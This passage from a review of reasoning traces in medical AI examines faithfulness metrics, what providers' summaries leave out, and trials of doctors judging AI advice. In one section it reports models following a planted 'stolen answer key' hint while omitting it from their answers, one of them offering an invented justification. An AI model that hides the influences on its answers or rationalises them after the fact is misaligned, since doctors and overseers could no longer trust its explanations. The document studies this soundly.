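*Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, published in September 2026, makes a more surprising claim. Bolla and colleagues gave six models 150 MedQA questions and found that the concepts models cited for correct answers were less likely to matter than those they cited for wrong answers. They used three measures:

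- The Explanation Stability Index asks each question ten times and averages the similarity between every pair of explanations.
- The Causal Faithfulness Score removes each cited concept from the question in turn and records how often the answer changes.
- The Perturbation Stability Score rewords the question three times and records how often the answer stays the same.

The second measure carries the argument. It works much like the removals by Afolabi and colleagues, so it also edits the case:

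score = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / all cited concepts

In the worked example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart, and GPT-4o-mini infers DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. The model cites five concepts, and its answer changes when the researchers remove three of them, which gives a score of 0.6. But two of those three, DiGeorge syndrome itself and hypoparathyroidism (a lack of parathyroid hormone that the syndrome can cause), are not findings in the case as printed. It is unclear what the researchers removed for these two. They may have deleted the answer option that mentions low parathyroid hormone, but deleting the option a model has chosen would naturally change its answer.

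Bolla and colleagues report that 23.3% of cited concepts mattered on average, although their figures for individual models average about 25%. The score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for wrong ones. The gap was largest for MiniMax-M2.5 (0.09 against 0.41) and not significant for OpenBioLLM-8B (0.25 against 0.32). They call this pattern the correctness paradox and suggest that models often reach right answers through shortcuts, then justify them with plausible clinical language.

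A simpler explanation is that models are less sure of their wrong answers. An uncertain model may change its answer after any disturbance, including none at all. Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times, so their own data show how often that happens:

| Model | Repeats that differed from the usual answer | Removals that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 28% |
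| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 28% |

If the models varied as much on the edited questions as on the repeated ones, random variation accounts for nearly all of OpenBioLLM-8B's score and most of MiniMax's, but only a small part of MedGemma's or distilled R1's. Bolla and colleagues do not subtract this variation from the scores. They find that scores tend to be higher when answers are less consistent (a correlation of −0.47), and conclude that consistency is a misleading sign of reliability. Random variation would produce at least part of this correlation.

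Difficulty has a similar effect. MiniMax's score was 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, and models give most of their wrong answers to hard questions. An easy question usually contains several findings that point to the same diagnosis, so removing one does not change the answer. This redundancy would lower the score for correct answers even if the model had used every concept it cited.

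The experiments by Afolabi and colleagues show the same pattern. Their published rates imply that about two thirds of removals changed ChatGPT-5's answer when its original answer was wrong, compared with 5% when it was right. The estimate for wrong answers is based on only eight of them, but it suggests that the model was guessing on those questions, which would be odd to count as faithfulness.

A related finding, that models agree on answers but not on reasons, has a similar problem. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, the concepts it cited overlapped by only 3% to 13%. The comparison probably counts different wordings of a concept as different concepts, so it doesn't show that the models had different reasons.

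Researchers had already run into this difficulty with Lanham and colleagues' finding that more capable models reason less faithfully. That finding rests on how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, which Lanham and colleagues count as a sign of unfaithfulness. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models. They noticed that weak models often favour one letter whatever the question, which makes their answers look stable, and corrected for it:

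corrected unfaithfulness = share of answers that stay the same with reasoning / share of letters that stay the same when the options are shuffled

After the correction, a model's accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in its unfaithfulness, and Bentham and colleagues doubted that the measure captured anything about faithfulness. Two extreme cases support their doubt. A model that always answers A scores 1/1 = 1. A model that is always right, with or without reasoning, keeps its letter only when shuffling the four options leaves the right one in place, about a quarter of the time, so it scores 1/0.25 = 4. Its score is worse because its answers are right, whatever its reasoning is like. Part of the 74% therefore comes from the correction, but the uncorrected measure also penalises a model for being able to answer correctly before it reasons.

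Testing the claim that correct answers are less faithful requires comparing right and wrong answers to equally difficult questions, with each unedited question repeated as a control. It would also help to compare removing cited findings with removing uncited findings of similar importance. If a model's answer changed more often when a cited finding was removed, a doctor could learn something from the citation about what the answer depended on, even if most single removals didn't change the answer.

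## What a summary keeps of detailed reasoning

Researchers can edit a model's trace only if they have access to it, and the companies behind the best-known commercial models do not release the traces. A doctor who uses one of these models can read at most a summary, so how much she can check depends on what the provider displays and what the summary leaves out.

### What providers display in late 2026

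The policies below apply to the programming interfaces a hospital would use to build a model into its own software. The companies' chat apps may show something different.

| Provider | By default | On request | Stated reason for withholding the full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hosted models | Answer only | Summary | User experience, competitive advantage and monitoring (September 2024); safety (a later guide) |
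| Anthropic, newer Claude models | Answer only | Summary | Preventing misuse |
| Google, Gemini models | Answer only | Summary | None |
| DeepSeek, V4 models | Full trace and answer | – | Does not withhold it |

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide that uses GPT-5.5 as its example, says the interface never returns the raw reasoning. Vercel, a hosting company that passes requests on to other companies' models, describes the summary option next to an example with GPT-6 Astra, so the policy apparently covers OpenAI's newest model too. OpenAI's sample summary, for a question about the capital of France, is mostly about keeping the answer short and friendly. It is written in the first person, as if the model were talking to itself, so a reader could easily mistake it for the raw reasoning.

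Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that a different model writes the summary. On newer models, the interface leaves out even the summary unless the developer asks for it, which lets the answer appear sooner. Asking Claude to write its internal reasoning into the answer instead may lead to a refusal. The October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking* already describes summaries for the Claude 4 models.

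Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar policy. The customer pays for the model's full thoughts but receives only a summary, which may be empty if the question was simple. The Japanese version, *Gemini の思考*, describes the same arrangement with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from September 2026. OpenAI's summaries can also be missing. One reply in a thread on its developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, calls this known and expected behaviour for o3 in some requests, particularly those that give the model tools.

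DeepSeek returns the whole trace in a separate field beside the answer, as DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* explains. OpenAI also lets anyone who runs gpt-oss, its open-weight model, read the raw trace, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* rules this out for its hosted models "for the time being".

### Why companies withhold the full text

When OpenAI released the first o1 model on 12 September 2024, it explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) why it hid the model's reasoning trace. The company argued that a hidden trace could help it monitor a model, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. This works only if the model can write freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the trace to follow its policies or to please readers. Without that training, the trace may contain things the company would not want users to see, so OpenAI hid it. The company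 also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their models on o1's reasoning. As a developer who builds on such models, he was unhappy with the decision.

Later explanations are shorter. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which covers o3 and o4-mini, mentions only safety. Anthropic refers to "preventing misuse" without saying what kind.

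The monitoring argument has some merit, because training a trace for display, as DeepSeek did when it made R1's traces more conversational, may make it more pleasant to read and less informative about the model. But a hospital can't inspect OpenAI's hidden traces, so it benefits only indirectly from OpenAI's monitoring.

OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace has disadvantages and said it tries to partly make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. A model trained to be helpful might still leave out a rejected diagnosis, even though a doctor checking the answer would find it useful.

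Withholding traces also limits what outside researchers can test. Anthropic does not let developers alter the reasoning that Claude continues from, so researchers can edit the patient's case but can't insert a false step into Claude's trace. For the most part, outside researchers can therefore edit traces only in open-weight models.

### What shortening can remove

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) found that the underlying reasoning of commercial models was more detailed than the summaries shown to users. The lost detail doesn't matter if it is only repetition. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but which ideas are key depends on the reader. A reader who wants to understand the answer needs the reasons for it, and one looking for a mistake also needs the reasons against it.

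The invented red-eye case illustrates four things that a summary can lose. It can't show how often real summaries lose them.

The most obvious omission is a rejected diagnosis. The trace considered uveitis and rejected it because the pupil was mid-dilated, but the summary mentioned neither uveitis nor the pupil. Suppose the patient had had uveitis before and had used some old pupil-widening drops that evening, which doctors prescribe for that condition. Her pupil would then be weak evidence about which disease she had. A doctor who knew about the drops and read the trace would see that the only argument against uveitis no longer held. A doctor who read only the summary would have no reason to connect the drops with the diagnosis.

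A summary can also leave out doubts. The trace ended with "angle closure fits better", which compares two possibilities. If it had added that nobody had yet examined the drainage angle, the doctor would have known which test to do next. A summary that reported only that the model "identified acute angle closure" would present a provisional judgement as a finding.

A summary may also leave out a correction. Suppose the model had first assigned the normal pressure of 15 to the painful eye and favoured uveitis, then corrected this because the painful eye was the one with a pressure of 54. Even though that correction was right, the model may not have corrected everything that followed from the mistake. A doctor who had seen the mix-up would know to check that the answer recommended treating the correct eye.

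Fourth, a summary can lose the order of the reasoning. If the referring doctor had written "I suspect angle closure", the model might have started its trace with that diagnosis and then searched for findings to support it. In the summary, the model "reviewed the eye symptoms and the raised pressure, and identified acute angle closure". This puts the evidence before the conclusion, which is how doctors are supposed to reason, but it would reverse the order in the trace. Even a full trace can be misleading about the order. Boppana and colleagues, whose study Young cites, examined models' internal activity and found that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing out reasoning.

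Summaries don't lose these things simply because they are short. The red-eye summary has 17 words, and so does this one:

> Pressure of 54 suggests angle closure. Considered uveitis, but it usually makes the pupil small, not mid-dilated.

The doctor learns from the second version what the alternative was and which finding ruled it out. However, the settings that the three companies describe control whether a summary appears and, at OpenAI, how detailed it is, and a hospital can't use them to request the rejected diagnoses specifically. A hospital running an open-weight model could write its own instructions for summarising the trace and compare the summary with the full trace.

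### Why the answer is not a summary

The best data on what disappears between a trace and what users read come from final answers. *Lie to Me* had found hint-related words in far more traces than answers, and Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined this gap case by case. He used the same 12 open-weight models and the same planted hints, and searched for the same words in the trace and the answer. With slightly different filtering, this left 10,506 responses in which a model had followed a misleading hint:

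| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Trace does not | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

More than half of the responses mentioned a hint in the trace but not in the answer. Almost none mentioned it only in the answer, although about 4% would have done so if mentions in the two texts had been independent. The share of responses that mentioned the hint only in the trace differed greatly between models. It was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1, but 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

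Young read more than 60 of the responses to see what had happened to the hints. In most cases from models with a large gap, the answer was just a letter. On a question about airway anatomy, Step-3.5-Flash's trace correctly described the right main bronchus as wider, shorter and more vertical than the left, which pointed to option A. The trace then cited the supposedly stolen answer key, which gave C, and followed it. The whole answer was "C". A doctor would learn nothing from this answer, but she could see that it came without an explanation.

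A second example is more troubling because the answer did give an explanation. The question was about diabetes and urinary catheters, which can become encrusted with minerals. R1's trace included the fact that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B, but R1 followed the hint and chose D, that diabetic patients are less likely to have encrusted catheters. Its answer explained that these patients pass more urine, which dilutes the minerals. This argument sounds reasonable but was not in the trace, and a doctor who read only the answer could not have known that R1 had found it after choosing D.

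The 55.4% depends on crude word lists. For the hint about the model's own earlier answer, the word "consistent" counted as a mention, so a trace containing the phrase "consistent with" in a description of a symptom and a disease would have counted too. Long traces are more likely to contain such a word by accident, which may help explain why this hint had the largest share of mentions only in the trace (72.2%). The lists could also miss real mentions. In answering the catheter question, Step-3.5-Flash attributed option D to "the provided answer key", but the words for that hint were "unauthorized", "stolen", "leaked" and "confidential", so this would not have counted as a mention. Young treats the answer as an attempt to disguise the source, which is only partly fair, since it hid how the key had been obtained but not that it had been used.

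None of these numbers measures what providers' summaries leave out. The model itself writes the stated justification for the user after its trace, whereas at Anthropic another model writes the summary to describe the trace. In the airway question, a summariser would have received the sentence about the answer key and might well have reported it, even though the answer contained only a letter. A summary can therefore reveal an influence that the justification omits, or the reverse. Young tested no commercial models, so his results can't show which happens more often.

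### The case for a shorter text

Full traces take a long time to read. OpenAI says its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one response. In Young's data, the typical trace had between 4,000 and 5,000. At about three quarters of a word per token, a trace of 4,300 tokens has roughly 3,200 words, which takes about 13 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Few doctors could spend that long on every patient, and a doctor who skims the trace may miss the same sentence that a summary would have dropped.

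Some of the length of a reasoning trace probably comes from unnecessary steps that the model learned to write in training. When Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on valid traces that included unnecessary steps, the models learned to write such steps too. A summary can leave these steps out without losing anything the reader needs.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested whether the text that is best for a model is also best for a reader. Their questions asked which events in a short passage had happened at the same time. For each question, they prepared four kinds of reasoning:

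- R1's full trace, taken from questions that R1 had answered correctly
- a summary of that trace in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o-mini
- an explanation of the answer, also by GPT-4o-mini
- a short, correct derivation produced by a program

The researchers first trained four small models on these texts. R1's full traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, so the summaries had lost something that helped the models learn. Correct information alone does not explain the difference, because the program's derivations were correct but among the least useful for training.

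They then recruited 100 people online and showed each five questions with one kind of reasoning. The table gives some of the ratings. The paper calls them medians, but the decimals suggest they are averages.

| | R1's trace | Summary | Program's derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.72 |
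| The reasoning is consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 |

People found R1's traces the hardest to follow and the most frustrating. Bhambri and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the traces and the program's derivations. They report no significance test comparing the traces with the summaries, but that difference is also large and is consistent with complaints that the traces ramble.

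The ratings for missing steps are the most interesting for a doctor. People rated the summaries as much more complete than the traces, although a faithful summary can't have fewer gaps than the trace it is drawn from. No participant saw both texts, so nobody could notice what the summary had left out. They were apparently judging how smoothly the text read. Bhambri and colleagues classify this question under "faithfulness", but it measures plausibility in the sense used here.

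The participants were not clinicians, and they could answer the questions from a few facts in the passage. Doctors may want more detail about a patient than these readers wanted about a list of dates. Physicians in the pancreatic cancer study rated R1's full traces higher than o1's filtered reasoning, so specialists may not always prefer the shorter text.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve performance and should produce separate explanations for users. This would solve the readability problem, but it would give users a text that had no part in producing the answer, like R1's explanation of the catheters. A summary of the trace is at least based on something the model wrote before it answered.

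### Which questions a summary can serve

A summary can help with the first question, whether the steps are true, but only for the steps it includes. If it includes the claim that uveitis never raises eye pressure, a doctor can reject it. She may not know whether the model or the summariser made the mistake, but she has reason to look again either way. Finding no false statements is much weaker evidence, because the summariser may have dropped a false step. In the school mathematics problems, for example, the summary "added up the organs in each manatee" would fit both a valid trace and one that used the wrong quantities.

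Summarizing also lowers measured agreement with an expert rationale. The original red-eye summary mentions the raised pressure and the symptoms in general, so a generous judge might credit it with one of the specialist's five points. Its recall would then be 0.2, compared with 0.6 for the trace, even though the model's reasoning is the same. A point that appears in the summary probably appeared in the trace, but a missing point may have been absent from the trace or dropped from the summary. Recall, like the level of detail in Zou and colleagues' study, can therefore differ between two models merely because of what their providers display.

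A summary is least useful for finding out what produced the answer. The model works from its trace and, at Anthropic, never receives the summary, so editing the summary could not change the answer. But if the summary includes the model's admission that it relied on the referral note, the doctor has learned something important. If the summary doesn't mention the note, she can't tell whether the model ignored it, used it without saying so, or wrote about it in a sentence that the summariser cut.

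On the last question, whether the text helps a reader catch an error, a summary might do better than a full trace because a busy doctor is more likely to finish it. But the summary has to include the alternatives and doubts that would make her recheck the answer. Readers in Bhambri and colleagues' study saw few gaps in the summaries, and a doctor who sees no gaps has little reason to go back to the patient's record.

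## Whether a trace helps people catch wrong answers

Only experiments with readers can show whether a trace makes a doctor more or less likely to accept a wrong answer, and the results depend on what the researchers measure.

### Being right more often and catching more errors

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 15 are wrong. One doctor sees only the answers, and another sees the trace as well.

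| | Answer only | Answer and trace |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 15) | 8 | 5 |
| Right answers rejected (of 85) | 10 | 3 |
| Correct at the end (of 100) | 83 | 87 |

The last row assumes that rejecting a wrong answer always leads the doctor to the right one, and that rejecting a right answer always leads her to a wrong one. In that case:

correct at the end = right answers kept + wrong answers rejected

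This gives 75 + 8 = 83 for the first doctor and 82 + 5 = 87 for the second. The doctor with the trace is more accurate because she overrules fewer right answers, even though she catches only a third of the wrong ones and the other doctor catches more than half.

A doctor who rejects angle closure may choose another wrong diagnosis, or she may order a decisive test. If every rejection led to such a test, every rejected case would end with the right diagnosis. The first doctor would finish with 93 correct answers and the second with 90, so the same decisions would make the bare answer look better. A trial that reports only final accuracy therefore can't show whether traces help people catch errors. It also has to report how many wrong answers readers rejected and how many right ones they kept.

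Calling a trace checkable is a claim about errors, and these two rates test it. A trace might still be useful in other ways, such as helping a doctor explain a decision to a patient, even if it never exposes an error. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that trust, reliance and accuracy often fail to capture when clinical AI is useful to doctors.

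### Step-by-step text in radiology

The closest trial with doctors comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed in their own diagnoses. A control group had no AI help, and three groups saw output from GPT-4 in different formats:

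- a standard output of about 63 words, with a diagnosis and little or no explanation
- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a step-by-step explanation of about 189 words that led to one diagnosis

GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model, wrote the steps because the prompt asked for them, so they are closer to a stated justification than to a trace like R1's.

Radiologists with the step-by-step text were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the standard output (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help physicians identify and correct a model's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists followed GPT-4 don't support that conclusion when the step-by-step text is compared with the standard output. They reported these rates separately for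 correct and incorrect explanations, so the rates are given as ranges.

| | Standard output | Step-by-step | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis correct | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Right diagnoses followed | 81.2–90.1% | 90.8–94.0% | 75.0–87.7% |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 25.0–30.6% | 30.4% | 63.3–80.0% |

The group sizes make it possible to calculate overall rates for the first two formats. With the standard output, radiologists followed about 28% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses and 89% of its right ones. With the step-by-step text, they followed about 30% and 92%. Right diagnoses that radiologists followed made up 66.7% of all answers in the standard group and 73.9% in the step-by-step group, and this 7.2-point difference accounts for the entire gain in accuracy. More than half of it arose because GPT-4 was right in one more case when it wrote out its steps,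 and the rest because radiologists followed a larger share of its right diagnoses. As in the invented example, accuracy rose without radiologists catching more errors.

The trial was too small to rule out an effect on how often radiologists followed wrong diagnoses. Radiologists judged a wrong diagnosis only about 120 times in the standard group and 92 times in the step-by-step group. The step-by-step text could have made them anywhere from 10 percentage points less likely to 14 points more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, and the true uncertainty is greater because each radiologist contributed several judgements.

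Spitzer and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the format from GPT-4's accuracy. In a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step text still had an advantage (P = 0.016). But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step text had no significant effect. They point out that this restriction excludes the cases in which the advice could make the most difference.

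Errors in the explanation did not deter the radiologists from following GPT-4's correct diagnoses. They followed them 94.0% of the time when the step-by-step explanation was flawed and 90.8% when it was sound. The two figures come from different cases, and a radiologist can recognise a disease from the image regardless of the explanation. Still, radiologists who were checking the steps should have hesitated more when the steps were flawed.

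The ranked list did worst, although it was the format that named alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses makes readers feel that nothing is missing. This weakens the case for including rejected diagnoses in a summary, at least without the findings that count against them. However, the comparison is uneven, because GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with the list and four with the step-by-step text. Some of the extra errors may have been harder to spot.

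### Deliberately wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers can measure it by planting errors in some of the recommendations, so that they know which ones a reader should reject.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of this kind from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians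 Wrong*.

The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group given unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group given advice with planted errors. The 14.4-point difference is an average over all six cases, but the advice differed in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the altered cases was about 29 points.

Automation bias explains only part of that, because the comparison group had error-free advice. The physicians with flawed advice saw a wrong recommendation and also lost the help of a correct one. A third group with no advice would have separated the two effects. The trial shows that trained doctors follow wrong advice, but it didn't vary how much reasoning they saw, so it can't show whether a trace makes this better or worse.

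Doctors can defer heavily to advice even when it is only a category. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review calls it plausible that fluent text increases such deference, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

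A warning from outside the answer can help people reason better when some of a model's advice is wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers calculated from the judgements of three different language models. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score combines all six cases, so it can't show whether the lights also led physicians to reject good advice. A traffic light takes about a second to read, so a trace that takes ten minutes should have to improve reasoning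 by more than this to justify the extra time.

Written cases may exaggerate the problem. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used fixed descriptions or structured tasks, whereas a doctor with a patient can ask another question. Some evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of physicians who had used the chatbot from the notes of those who had not, and the classifier did little better than chance. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually suggested what the physicians would have written anyway, and the test does not show what happened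 when the chatbot was wrong.

### Real traces and lay readers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran the best experiment on actual reasoning traces, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high school graduates online and showed them DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

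Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation arguing for the answer, or one arguing both for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
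| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the table, participants accepted right answers about 15 percentage points more often with the trace than without it, and wrong answers almost exactly as often. These results don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. At these rates, readers of the 100 answers in the invented example would catch about 7 of the 15 wrong ones with or without a trace, but they would reject 21 right answers with it and 34 without.

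The researchers' own measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 41.9% with the trace and 47.3% with the answer alone, although the researchers write in their discussion that traces increased it. Arguments for and against gave the lowest figure, 40.9%, and were the only format that clearly lowered the acceptance of wrong answers in the sample, from 54.2% to 46.9%. But each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements, so this fall could easily be due to chance. The rise in accepted right answers is less likely to be due to chance.

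Readers who saw the trace caught no more errors than those who didn't, although the auditors had hoped they would catch more. They also didn't accept more wrong answers, the outcome Kambhampati and colleagues had feared. The trace mostly made people more confident in correct answers.

The danger is clearer in the participants' own opinions. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and only 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A feeling of having understood the trace therefore went with accepting the answer and not with judging it well. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports a similar pattern with flawed reasoning chains, in which readers who agreed with the model and trusted it more detected fewer errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations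 made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. On medical questions, laypeople's trust had little connection with physicians' ratings of accuracy for two of the three models in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*

The effect of a trace may depend on how much the reader already knows, and a doctor knows far more about her cases than these participants knew about their problems. When participants said they couldn't solve a problem, they correctly judged 46.7% of answers without any explanation and 58.9% with the trace. When they said they knew the answer, they correctly judged 80.0% without any explanation and 63.6% with the trace. This drop may not be real, because it is based on few judgements, but a trial with specialists should look for it.

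### Finding the faulty step

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether people can find the wrong step in a model's reasoning, which is a different task from deciding that its answer is wrong. They showed 50 people, recruited through university classes, reasoning by GPT-5 on arithmetic, factual and logical questions. The reasoning came in six formats, such as a direct answer, plain steps, or a plan followed by its execution. Some of the texts contained one planted error.

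Readers identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time with plain steps, 60.0% with the direct answer and 57.1% with the plan. Yet more people preferred the plan overall (26%, compared with 22% for plain steps). Readers also wrongly flagged an error in 19.2% of correct texts with the plan, compared with 7.7% with plain steps. Those two percentages are consistent with five and two false alarms, each out of 26, so the difference may be due to chance.

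This is the most encouraging result for people who want to audit traces, because ordinary readers could find a fault in a text that set out its steps. But the task was easier than auditing a real trace. The texts had about four steps, while a real trace can have hundreds, and participants knew they were looking for an error. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so they could notice when one version differed from the others, which a doctor with only one trace can't do.

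### The trial that is missing

None of these experiments gave doctors a reasoning model's full trace and measured how many wrong answers they caught. Spitzer and colleagues did not show their doctors such traces, and Palod and colleagues' study of traces did not include doctors.

In the missing trial, every group would see the same answers, so that a better prompt could not raise accuracy by itself. One group would see only the answers, another would also see the provider's summary, and a third would see the answers with the full trace. The errors should be ones that a model actually made, because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot. They should also occur at a realistic rate, because people read differently when they expect half the answers to be wrong.

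Such a trial need not be huge. To distinguish the catch rates in the invented example (8 of 15 and 5 of 15) with the usual 80% power, researchers would need about 92 judgements of wrong answers in each group. If each doctor saw 20 answers, 3 of them wrong, each group would need about 31 doctors, or somewhat more because judgements by the same doctor tend to be similar.

### Checking each claim

Someone who favours auditing could reply that nobody should judge a text by whether it sounds right, as the readers in these studies did, and that a doctor should instead check each claim against the patient's record, a guideline or the literature. Such checks work whatever produced the text.

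*FaithMed* breaks this kind of checking into parts. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, train models that can search medical texts, and they grade the reasoning on five steps from evidence-based medicine:

1. Ask: turn the problem into a clear clinical question.
2. Acquire: search for evidence that bears on it.
3. Appraise: judge whether the evidence is relevant and supports the claim.
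4. Apply: fit the evidence to this patient.
5. Assess: review the reasoning and the decision as a whole.

In one case, a 12-year-old with leprosy has four numb patches of skin. According to the guidance the trained model found, leprosy with six or more patches is multibacillary, the more extensive form. An untrained model chose the three-drug treatment for adults with that form. The trained model counted the patches and chose two drugs. A doctor could catch the untrained model's mistake by comparing the number of patches in the record with the threshold in the guidance, without knowing how the model works.

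To grade the steps, Zhang and colleagues worked with clinicians on an initial set of 26 yes-or-no criteria. A language model applied these to 300 samples of reasoning. The researchers then merged criteria that gave nearly the same results, had the vague ones rewritten, and dropped any that more than 95% or less than 5% of the samples met. Fifteen criteria remained, and a medical expert made the final edits.

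Dropping criteria that models nearly always meet makes sense in training, where they provide almost no signal, but it would be a mistake in a checklist for doctors. If a model checks for a drug allergy in 96 cases out of 100, the checklist should still include that item so that doctors can catch the four cases where the model doesn't.

In training, each step's score counts alongside the correctness of the final answer:

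A(step) = A(answer) + 0.05 × A(process)

A(answer) compares the attempt's result with the results of other attempts at the same question, as in R1's training. A(process) compares the step's score on the criteria with the scores of similar steps. A sound step can therefore receive a higher reward than an unsound one in the same attempt, which was not possible with R1-Zero's rewards.

These rewards made two small models 5.8 points more accurate on average than rewards for the answer alone. The models' reasoning also met more of the criteria. The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 90.4% on asking, 53.9% on acquiring, 48.5% on appraising, 41.4% on applying and 19.1% on assessing. DeepSeek-R1 scored even lower on assessing, at 14.6%. The models are weakest at reviewing the decision, so a doctor who checks their work should probably put most effort there.

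"Faithful" in the title means that the evidence supports the reasoning, not that the reasoning produced the answer. Zhang and colleagues concede that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria while still making some unsupported claims. They used a language model to grade the reasoning and did not test whether the reasoning helps people catch errors.

### What the check misses

The leprosy case also shows that a claim can match its source and still be out of date. In 2018 the World Health Organization recommended all three drugs for both forms of leprosy, with a shorter course for the milder one. The trained model applied its evidence correctly but chose the wrong drugs by the 2018 recommendation, so a doctor has to check the date of the guidance as well as its content.

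A larger problem is that a trace can leave out important facts. Suppose the red-eye patient's record says that a retinal vein in that eye became blocked three months ago, but the trace doesn't mention it. Such a blockage can cause new blood vessels to grow over the drainage angle and close it, which needs different treatment from an ordinary attack. The trace's claims about the pressure, the haloes and the pupil would all still pass a check against the record. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the system did not prompt her. Checking a trace's claims protects mainly against errors of commission.

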